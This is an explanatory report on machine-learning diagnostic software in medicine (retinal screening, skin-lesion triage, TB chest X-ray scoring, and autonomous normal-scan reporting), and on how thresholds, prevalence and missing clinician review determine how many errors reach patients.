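# Machine-learning systems in medical testing and diagnosis: how errors reach patients without human review

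## What a diagnostic model does and where clinicians check it

A diagnostic model is software that has learned from past cases to turn a patient's image, signal, test result or record into a finding or a risk score. Hospitals, laboratories and screening programmes use these models on mammograms, CT scans, photographs of the retina, heart traces and blood samples. In most of these uses, a clinician also looks at the image or weighs the result, and so has a chance to catch the software's errors before they harm anyone. Some systems now issue results without this check. In other cases, a clinician is supposed to check the result but does so only after it has gone out, or checks it and agrees with a wrong answer.

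How many errors reach patients therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and on what stands between its output and the patient.

### From scan or sample to patient

At a breast screening appointment, a radiographer takes the X-ray images and checks them for blur or poor positioning before the woman leaves. This first human check covers only image quality. The images go to the hospital's archive, and a copy goes to the model. The model treats each image as a grid of numbers and runs it through a long series of calculations, whose settings its developers fitted to past mammograms with known outcomes. It returns a score, such as 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then compares the score with a threshold, also called the operating point, and counts scores above it as positive and scores below it as negative. Nobody looks at the individual case at this stage. The manufacturer, sometimes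 together with the hospital, set the threshold in advance, and the same threshold applies to every woman.

The most important check comes next, when a radiologist opens the images, with or without the software's output beside them, and writes a report. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads the images. Many European programmes use two. Vara, a Berlin company that sells software to such programmes, says around 97% of mammograms are normal, so most of that double reading confirms that nothing is there. The woman then gets a letter. If it calls her back, more people check the finding. She has further images and perhaps a biopsy, which a pathologist examines. If the letter gives a normal result, it may be a year or more before anyone examines her breasts again, at the next screening round.

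A blood sample follows a similar route, but the doctor is less able to check the model's result. A nurse draws and labels the blood, laboratory staff confirm that the sample is usable, an analyser measures it, and a model turns the measurements into a result. One example is the TriVerity test, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2025. According to BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*, the test measures RNA from genes that respond to infection and sorts emergency patients with suspected sepsis by whether the cause looks bacterial, viral or non-infectious. The doctor can check whether the result fits the patient's temperature, blood pressure and history, but cannot reread the RNA pattern the way a radiologist rereads a scan. The doctor can therefore catch an implausible result but has little chance of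 catching a wrong one that seems plausible.

### Measures of accuracy

Developers test a model on cases whose true diagnosis they know from another source, such as a biopsy or several years of follow-up. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. A test with a sensitivity of 87% misses 13 of every 100 people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90% means a false alarm for 10 of every 100 who don't. Developers need to report the two figures separately because a useless test can still have high overall accuracy (the share of all results that are correct). If 97% of mammograms are normal, a program that labeled every mammogram normal would be right 97% of the time but would never find a cancer.

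Lowering the threshold makes more cases positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity; raising it does the reverse. The choice of threshold depends on a judgment of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and on who reviews the negatives. A threshold that is acceptable when a radiologist reads every scan may be a poor one when nobody reads the scans that score below it.

Researchers often summarise a model's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. The AUC equals the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With three diseased and four healthy patients there are twelve such pairs, and if the diseased patient has the higher score in ten of them, the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Because the AUC depends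 only on the order of the scores, it does not measure the model's errors at the threshold a hospital uses. If every score were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would classify every case as negative.

In a well-calibrated model, the scores match observed frequencies, so about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the disease. Halving the scores would destroy this match. Calibration matters most where a doctor or an automatic rule acts on the number itself, for instance by ordering a scan for everyone above 10%.

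All these figures belong to the patients on whom the developers measured them, and they can fall elsewhere through dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Even with no such fall, neither sensitivity nor specificity answers the question that a patient with a result in her hand would ask, which is how likely the result is to be right. That is the predictive value: the share of positive results, or of negative results, that are correct. For positive results the formula is

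positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the disease.

### The same test in two populations

Suppose a clinic and a screening programme each give 10,000 people a test with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. In the clinic, 10% of those tested have the disease, and in the screening programme, 2% do.

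| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct positives | 870 | 174 |
| Missed cases | 130 | 26 |
| People without the disease | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| False alarms | 900 | 980 |
| Correct negatives | 8,100 | 8,820 |
| Positive predictive value | 49% | 15% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The software is the same in both columns. In the clinic, a positive result is about as likely to be right as wrong, while in the screening programme more than five out of six positives are false alarms. To work out how likely a positive result is to be correct, a hospital therefore needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients, as well as the manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity.

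The negative predictive value in the bottom row is as high as 99.7% largely because 98% of these people were healthy to begin with. The test still misses about one in eight of those who are ill.

Missed cases are also much harder to find afterwards than false alarms. A false alarm usually leads to another test, which exposes the mistake. To find the 26 missed cases, someone would have to review all 8,846 negative results, or about 340 for each case found. At 10% prevalence, the figure is about 63. Reviewing negatives is most tedious when the disease is rare, so screening programmes would like to hand that work to software, and an error there can go unnoticed for a long time.

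### Types of software by role

Software can use the same score in quite different ways. US rules classify radiology software mainly by what it shows the clinician. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* lists four device types: software that marks, software that grades, software that does both, and triage software.

Software that marks a region of an image leaves the judgement to the clinician. The federal definition, reproduced by FindLaw, covers devices that direct clinicians' attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities while they interpret it. One such product, from Overjet, highlights dark areas around tooth roots on dental X-rays. Its FDA record, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describes it as an additional aid and not a replacement for the dentist's complete review.

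According to Vara, software that grades suspicion marks a finding and also assigns it a level of suspicion or a category, such as a mass or a calcification, and almost all modern breast software works this way. It has its own entry in the federal code, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. This software gives clinicians an opinion to agree or disagree with, which leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better evidence.

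Triage software reorders or filters the cases clinicians read. Under the FDA definition, it identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for review and gives no other information from its analysis. One triage product for screening mammograms flags 6.37% of exams at a sensitivity of 84.4%, according to the Innolitics copy of its record. Out of 10,000 mammograms, it would move about 640 up the list and leave roughly one in six of the exams it should flag where they were. A radiologist still reads those exams, so a miss causes a delay. The harm from that delay is small for a routine mammogram but may be very large for a bleed in the brain. The harm grows if staff start to treat the absence of a flag as a normal result, which triage software is not authorised to give.

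An autonomous system produces results that people act on without a clinician reading the underlying image or data. Vara likewise defines such a system as one that reports a case in place of a radiologist. The first autonomous use in diagnostic imaging was retinal screening for diabetic eye disease.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. When the FDA reclassified region-marking software in 2020, it had to explain in the Federal Register (2020) that one example under discussion was likely a diagnostic device and another likely a triage device. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, the agency proposes ranking devices on two scales, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026): how far the device moves from giving information towards acting by itself, and how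 bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output.

A clinician's ability to check software can determine whether it counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the law exempts certain decision-support software if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. This condition does not address whether a busy professional actually does so.

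### How many devices the FDA has authorised

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices authorised for sale in the United States. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the version of 4 September 2026, the latest of them a decision of 29 June. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the same total. *CDRH New* (2026), the update log of the FDA's device centre, confirms the date of that version but contains no count. The Congressional Research Service figure of about 1,450 appears to be out of date rather than wrong. It dates from 10 June, six days before an earlier update of the list, and is consistent with the total of 1,451 that trade press reported for the end of 2025.

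Most authorisations are recent. The first entry, PAPNET, a system for rechecking cervical smears, dates from 1995. IntuitionLabs counts only 42 authorisations in the two decades to 2015, compared with 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025.

Radiology accounts for 1,230 devices in Mesko's tabulation, or 76% of the total. Cardiovascular devices follow with 154 and neurology with 76, so these three specialties make up about nine in ten. There are few laboratory medicine devices. A study by Golshani and Joseph of the list to December 2025 found nine records under pathology and six under microbiology, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from Golshani's own company. Golshani attributes radiology's lead to its existing digital images, common file standards and systems for sending scans to a reader. That seems plausible, though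 the study did not test it.

The FDA's total is a poor guide to how much diagnosis software now does, because it counts authorisations rather than use. The FDA also warns that its list is not comprehensive. Many of the listed products take measurements rather than diagnose. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that quantitative image analysis was the most common application. The total also leaves out chatbots, since Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI.

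A place on the list also doesn't show that a device improves patients' outcomes. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for devices cleared by early December 2025. He could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Such a search can miss unpublished work, but the gap between the number of devices cleared and the number tested is too wide for that to explain much of it.

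### Three senses of "without human review"

People use the phrase "without human review" for three situations that call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the system is designed to work without human review. The manufacturer built it to report results on its own, the regulator accepted that, and the hospital knows it. Avoiding errors then depends on the model's accuracy in the patients it is actually used on, on rules about which patients and images it may handle, and on monitoring. With the test in the table, all 26 patients missed in the screening programme would get a normal result.

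Some workflows include review by a clinician, but the review comes too late or is skipped. A laboratory result may reach a patient's phone on a Friday night and her doctor on Monday, or an unflagged scan may sit in a queue while the patient gets worse. The clinician may be able to spot the error, but the failure lies in timing and staffing, so better software is only part of the remedy.

A clinician can also review a case on time and still sign off on a wrong result. How much the review protects patients depends on whether the clinician's mistakes are independent of the software's. Suppose 1,000 people have the disease, and the software and the clinician would each miss 13% of them when working alone. If their errors are independent and either can flag a case, about 17 people are missed by both. If the clinician always follows the software, 130 are missed, the same number as with no clinician.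 Real clinicians fall somewhere between those figures, and the hospital's records would show all 1,000 cases as reviewed.

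## Tests that give a diagnosis with no clinician reading them

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues noted in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) that fewer than half of those in the United States keep to the recommended schedule. Most of these patients see a family doctor, who may not feel able to judge a retina. IDx-DR, which the company Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, allows the examination to be done in the family doctor's office without an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine, under special controls for devices of its type.

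### From the camera to the result

A clinic staff member takes four photographs, two of each eye. Within seconds, one model checks whether they show the right part of the retina with good enough focus, colour and exposure. If they fail, the staff member tries again, and after repeated failures the system recommends drops to widen the pupils.

Once the photographs pass, a second set of models searches them for tiny bulges in the vessel walls, bleeding and fatty deposits, which are signs of the disease. Another algorithm combines these findings into one result for the patient. If the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, it tells her to come back in 12 months. The software sends the result directly to her electronic record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

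A false alarm means a worrying wait and an unnecessary trip for the patient, but the specialist who examines her will find the mistake before anyone treats her. If the test misses her disease, she isn't called back for a year, and the next chance to find it is her next screening, if she attends.

A patient may also have an eye disease that the software does not look for. In the 2018 trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. It also gave a negative result to 13 of 26 people with deposits or pigment changes that can point to macular degeneration. These results were correct about retinopathy, but a patient who hears that her eye test was negative may well skip the full examination that would have found the other disease.

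### The 2018 trial of IDx-DR

Abràmoff and colleagues, whose affiliations include the manufacturer, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing staff operated the system after about four hours of training. Expert photographers then took cross-sectional scans and wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes. A specialist reading centre graded these images, and its grades served as the reference standard.

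The researchers could analyse data from 819 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. The reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of these cases. It gave a negative result to 556 of the other 621 people. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, both above the targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA. The software produced a result for 96.1% of the people the reading centre had graded.

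With 25 missed cases, about one in 23 negative results was wrong. That rate would be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers had recruited extra people at high risk. The software found all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to sight, so most of the people it missed did not need urgent treatment. It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina, missing 3 of 19 cases. This swelling is easier to see on a cross-sectional scan than on a flat photograph.

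An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Sensitivity fell to 87% in the trial partly because the test was stricter, with reference photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images the software received. The trial figure is also uncertain because 40 people had no complete reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

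### Later systems, and how many referred patients reach a specialist

Two competitors followed. Eyenuk's EyeArt received FDA clearance in 2020, and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS works with handheld cameras. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* gives the trial results for both.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients or eyes with a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
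| IDx-DR | 87.2% | 90.7% | 96.1% |
| EyeArt | about 96% | about 88% | 97% |
| AEYE-DS | 92–93% | 89–94% | over 99% |

The products cannot be ranked from these figures, because each trial had its own patients and cameras. Seven retinal algorithms gave widely different results when tested on the same images from US veterans. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest trial evidence, from three prospective studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Most of its authors work for the manufacturer.

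In a larger study in England, researchers tested EyeArt on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in the national programme. It found 95.7% of the cases that needed referral, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. This is strong evidence about accuracy in an established programme with experienced photographers, but weaker evidence about accuracy in a family doctor's office. More broadly, *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* criticises many studies for using high-quality image sets and so overlooking missing and poor photographs.

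A correct referral protects a patient's sight only if the patient sees the specialist. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Rwandan trial in which software screened 827 people with diabetes and found that 275 needed referral. The researchers gave half of these patients the result at once and told the others only after a human had graded the images. Of those told at once, 51.5% saw the specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Even with the faster result, nearly half of the referred patients did not see the specialist.

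### Photographs the software cannot read

A photograph that fails the quality check yields no diagnosis. In the IDx-DR trial, 33 people ended up without one, and 10 of them had more than mild retinopathy. Such patients lose little if the clinic refers them to a specialist, but if it sends them home, those with retinopathy become missed cases that the software's sensitivity doesn't include. If the ten in the trial are counted as missed, the system found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. Cataract is a common cause of failure, so the patients without a result tend to be older.

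*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that poorly resourced clinics in Thailand had difficulty taking photographs that met the quality threshold of Google's model. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics. They also found that before the system arrived, nurses first assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist, and that the nurses' skill at reading the images varied. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images in Thai screening at 8% to 39%, and mentions poor lighting and unreliable connections.

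A strict quality threshold is a reasonable safeguard because a model may miss disease in a dark or blurred image. But it also means that more patients must return or travel to a specialist, even though the local test was meant to spare some of them a difficult trip to a hospital.

The later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, handled this more safely. The clinics referred 2,412 of its 7,651 patients, and an unreadable image was one of the grounds for referral. Retina specialists also looked at every image, so its 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease came from a system with a human check.

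Manufacturers have since made the photographs easier to take. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that LumineticsGo, the handheld successor to IDx-DR, needs only one image per eye. As a result, it captures less of the retina. Better equipment has not solved the problem everywhere. MDedge reported on a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. A clinic can therefore learn little from a manufacturer's figure of 96% or 99% until it has counted its own failures.

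### Tuberculosis screening and the local threshold

In 2021 the World Health Organization issued guidance allowing software to replace human readers of chest X-rays when health services screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The software gives each X-ray a score. People who score above a threshold provide sputum for a molecular test that detects the bacterium's genetic material, and people who score below it usually go home without that test. The molecular test corrects most of the software's false positives, but a person with tuberculosis and a low score can go on infecting others until symptoms make them return for care.

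The threshold determines how many people are missed and how many tests a programme must pay for. *Beyond overall accuracy* shows this trade-off in a large project in the Philippines that used qXR, one of the main products. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of molecular tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, but it also increased the share of tuberculosis cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%.

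Suppose a programme would otherwise carry out 10,000 molecular tests, and 500 of the people have tuberculosis. Based on the Philippine figures, the higher threshold would save 1,700 more tests than the lower one but miss 50 people with tuberculosis instead of 22. That is about 61 tests saved for each additional person missed. A programme with plenty of test cartridges should keep the lower threshold, but one that runs out every month might accept the higher one if the saved tests let it screen another village.

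Programmes also serve different patients. Scars from an old infection, for example, can raise the score of a person who is now healthy. The right threshold may therefore vary with age and sex. Researchers in Uganda tested this in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. A new version of the software can also change the scores. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes how a programme in the Tondo district of Manila set its own threshold.

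To set a threshold well, a programme needs to know how many cases score below it, but screening does not normally measure this. The Philippine figures for missed cases are estimates, because most people with a negative X-ray had no molecular test. The Ugandan researchers reduced the problem by asking for sputum from everyone who scored above 0.1, far below the thresholds in the Philippine example, but they still had to rely on assumptions for scores below 0.1. To get a firmer answer, a programme would have to test a random sample of the people it is about to send home, at least for a few months.

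### Skin cancer: DERM in the NHS

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions in England's National Health Service (NHS). Family doctors refer patients with suspicious lesions to an urgent cancer pathway, and about 6% of these patients turn out to have skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and DERM assigns it a diagnosis. If DERM labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If DERM labels it benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

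Hospitals use DERM either autonomously or with a "second read", in which a clinician checks the photographs before the patient is discharged. NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a second read, and to move to autonomous use once they have confidence in their procedures. It wants the second read to continue for patients with black or brown skin. These conditions come from a May 2025 decision by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommended DERM for three years while the NHS collects more evidence. About a quarter of lesions on the pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms, soles or nails.

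Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust says in *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with world-first autonomous AI technology* (2025) that it discharges patients with benign lesions without a review by the dermatology team. It has since extended the service to West Middlesex University Hospital. In October 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 trusts in the NHS South East region would start using DERM from the autumn, and called this the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. The company says 25 trusts already use the software. That number covers use both with and without clinician review, so it does not show how many trusts let DERM discharge patients alone.

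The largest set of results comes from the manufacturer. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 90,236 lesions with a final diagnosis, from patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM's sensitivity for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, was 96.9%, so it missed about 59 of 1,889 melanomas. Of the lesions it called benign, 99.5% were not skin cancer and 99.9% were not melanoma.

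In its announcement, Skin Analytics quotes the 99.5% as the rate at which DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer". This is a negative predictive value, the share of lesions labelled benign that are not cancer. With only 6% of referrals cancerous, labelling lesions at random would score about 94%. Of 1,000 lesions that DERM labels benign, about five would be skin cancers, roughly one of them a melanoma.

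In this study a dermatologist also read every case, a protection that patients lose when DERM is used autonomously. The dermatologist also supplied the final diagnosis for benign lesions that nobody biopsied, so a melanoma that both DERM and the dermatologist took for a harmless mole would count as a correct result.

There is much less evidence on patients discharged on DERM's result alone. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented results for 8,391 patients on the autonomous pathway at two hospitals. Skin Analytics attributes the evaluation to Chelsea and Westminster. After exclusions, the hospitals discharged 31% and 25% of patients on DERM's result alone, or between 2,100 and 2,600 people in total. HealthDay describes false negatives as "rare" and mentions no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up, but does not give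 the number of missed cancers or the length of follow-up. At the rates in the manufacturer's own study, a group this size would be expected to include around a dozen skin cancers, most of them not melanomas. A reassured patient with a small melanoma may not return for a long time, so the absence of early harm is weak evidence of safety.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) raised a related problem with an earlier Skin Analytics study of two NHS trusts. They pointed out in a commentary, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, that the company had changed the algorithm partway through the study. In its *Response*, the company accepted that the critics were partly right about attrition bias, the distortion that arises when some patients' outcomes are missing, but held that this did not substantially undermine the results.

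Comparisons with dermatologists also leave room for doubt. NICE's *Committee discussion* cites one study in which DERM found 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs found 97.0%, and another in which DERM found 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patient found 93.8%. NICE saw no evidence that DERM is less sensitive, but noted that neither study had tested for equivalence. Skin Analytics' claim that DERM is "independently proven" to do at least as well as a face-to-face assessment therefore goes further than NICE does. In a newer study of lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy, a version called DERM+ found 93.7% of 126 melanomas, missing about eight, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026).

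### Access to a test and the missing second reader

The case for autonomous testing is strongest where patients would otherwise not be examined. Only 39.3% of people in low- and middle-income countries adhere to screening for diabetic retinopathy, compared with 66.9% in high-income countries, according to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*. Testing patients at an appointment they already attend can raise these rates. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, autonomous software raised the completion rate to 100%. Specialist examination is also an imperfect standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

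If half of 1,000 people with more than mild retinopathy see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, 365 get a diagnosis. Software that screens all 1,000 at a sensitivity of 87% flags 870. If 51.5% of those then reach a specialist, as in the Rwandan trial, 448 receive care. At the 39.6% rate in the trial's slower arm, only 345 do, which is fewer than the 365 diagnosed without the software. The figures come from different countries, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that a clinic can gain more by helping referred patients keep their appointments than by buying slightly more accurate software.

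The objection to autonomous reading concerns the 130 people whom the software misses. Because they have received a reassuring result, they may be less likely to seek another examination than people who were never screened. No second reader sees their photographs, and the clinic does not learn of the mistake. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* therefore describes the loss of any continual feedback as the drawback of autonomous reading. A manufacturer can take on legal liability, as *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says the maker of IDx-DR does by contract, but someone must discover the error before liability matters.

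In English skin cancer care, the choice between using DERM alone and adding a second read is closer, because the alternative to DERM is usually a dermatologist with a long queue. England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies, according to a 2021 national report cited by NICE. Analysts who advised NICE estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, cutting missed cancers from five in every 100 to about two. But it also uses up much of the time that DERM was meant to free, since second readers at two trusts overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges. Many of those patients presumably had nothing seriously wrong.

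DERM's effect on waits is less certain than its supporters suggest. Thomas and colleagues estimated a 62% gain in clinical capacity compared with face-to-face care. Yet *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, by Carson, Fleming and colleagues, examined 24 NHS trusts and found no consistent fall in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis, with some trusts improving and others getting worse. When NICE announced its decision, the British Association of Dermatologists recommended that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence, The Independent reported in *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. The South East rollout could supply that evidence if the trusts follow the patients DERM discharges for several years and record how many turn out to have cancer.

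## Scans reported as normal by software alone

DERM sorts skin lesions into those that a dermatologist must see and those for which a hospital can discharge the patient. Rule-out software sorts scans in a similar way. It scores each scan for signs of disease, reports those with the lowest scores as normal, and passes the rest to a radiologist.

A false alarm does little harm in this design, because a radiologist reads the scan as they would have without the software. Developers can therefore set the threshold low enough that the software clears almost no sick patients, even though it then clears only some of the healthy ones. In the typical error, a scan that shows disease scores below the threshold, and the patient gets a normal report without a radiologist opening the images.

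### The arithmetic of rule-out

Suppose a screening programme takes 100,000 mammograms, 600 of the women have cancer, and the software releases half of the scans unread.

| Share of cancers that stay with human readers | Cancers released as normal | Share of released results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 99.99% |
| 97% | 18 | 99.96% |
| 50% (scans released at random) | 300 | 99.4% |

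The share of correct results is as poor a guide here as it was for DERM. It barely changes from the first row to the second, although three times as many women get false reassurance. Hospitals should instead look at the share of cancers that still go to human readers. As in tuberculosis screening, this is hard to measure once the software is in use.

A radiologist would also have missed some of the 6 or 18 cancers, so only the ones a radiologist would have found count as harm from releasing the scans unread.

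### Where ChestLink is in use

The first rule-out product for chest X-rays was ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. In 2022 it received a CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union. It sorts X-rays into "high-confidence normal" and everything else, and writes the final report for the first group. The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April (Sectra, 2026).

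The CE mark allows hospitals to use ChestLink without a radiologist, but few seem to do so. The clearest example is Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania that uses it on chest X-rays from occupational health checks. According to a case study by Oxipit, ChestLink reports about 80% of these X-rays as normal, and the examining doctor acts on those results without waiting for a radiologist. Lithuanian payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, but the radiologist can sign after the doctor has acted.

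Other hospitals have kept human review. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found it could report 15% to 20% of them as normal. According to Oxipit's account of the project, the hospital has not moved to autonomous reporting, because a physician must validate results before they go out. The Vestre Viken hospital trust in Norway is piloting ChestLink to draft reports on normal X-rays for radiologists to review, and hopes to drop this review later (Oxipit, 2025).

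Autonomous reporting of X-rays is currently illegal in the United Kingdom, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). The rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the report. They do not affect DERM because it works from photographs.

### Tests of ChestLink in Birmingham and Denmark

In the largest of these comparisons, Sonam Vadera and colleagues in Birmingham checked ChestLink's results against 82,761 existing clinical reports. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* previewed the results before a conference in December 2024. A text-analysis program classed 37,048 of the reports as normal. ChestLink classed 9,821 X-rays as normal, or 26.5% of that number according to AuntMinnie. In 426 cases, ChestLink classed an X-ray as normal when the clinician had reported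 an abnormality, and 15 of these were clinically significant.

These figures are slightly inconsistent, because an X-ray that the clinician reported as abnormal cannot be one of the 37,048. The 9,821 either includes the 426, which leaves 9,395 X-rays that the software and clinicians agreed were normal, or excludes them. Either way, about 4% of the X-rays that ChestLink cleared conflicted with the clinical report, and about one in 650 (0.15%) had a significant finding. As in the manufacturer's study of DERM, an abnormality that both the clinician and the software missed counted as a correct result.

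An earlier study in four Danish hospitals avoided this weakness by having three chest radiologists read the X-rays again. Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), analysed X-rays of 1,529 patients from January 2020. AuntMinnie identifies the software as ChestLink. The software wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including one of the 617 with critical findings. It correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study.

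ChestLink therefore cleared 130 X-rays, and ten of them, or one in 13, were abnormal. The error rate among cleared X-rays was higher than in Birmingham, probably because 72% of the Danish patients had abnormal X-rays. In both places, the software passed on about 99% of abnormal X-rays for human review. The same software would make far fewer mistakes per cleared X-ray among healthy workers in Lithuania.

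The original hospital reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. Comparing these rates with ChestLink's higher ones is unfair to the radiologists, because ChestLink also did not clear 309 of the 429 normal X-rays. A radiologist who flagged that many normal X-rays as suspicious would also miss very few abnormal ones.

### The software's misses were more serious

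The Danish group made a fairer comparison in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), which tested a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,961 patients. The hospital reports had missed 158 of the 1,231 X-rays with a noteworthy finding, so the researchers set the software's threshold to miss the same number. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or the report.

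Of the software's misses, 27 were critical, meaning that a radiologist would call the referring doctor at once or check that someone had acted on the finding. The software made critical misses on 2.2% of the noteworthy X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists' reports, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Louis Plesner, the lead author, suggested that radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret an image, which the software does not do. He concluded in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist if it is to report alone.

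A stricter threshold can make up for the difference. The software had as many critical misses as the reports when its sensitivity was 95.4%, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, and it had fewer at 98% and above. The study's percentages give these counts:

| Software's sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared (of 730) | Noteworthy X-rays cleared by mistake (of 1,231) |
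|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 |
| 99% | 344 | 12 |
| 98% | 385 | 24 |

A hospital that lowers its software's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% clears 15 more normal X-rays for each additional miss. Lowering it from 99% to 98% clears only three or four more per additional miss. Most of these misses would not be critical, but the second change seems not to be worthwhile because it saves little extra work.

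### Results from chest X-ray software in live use

The Danish studies used old X-rays, so no patient's care depended on the software. Plesner called for a prospective study, which would follow patients as the software handles their scans, before hospitals adopt it widely.

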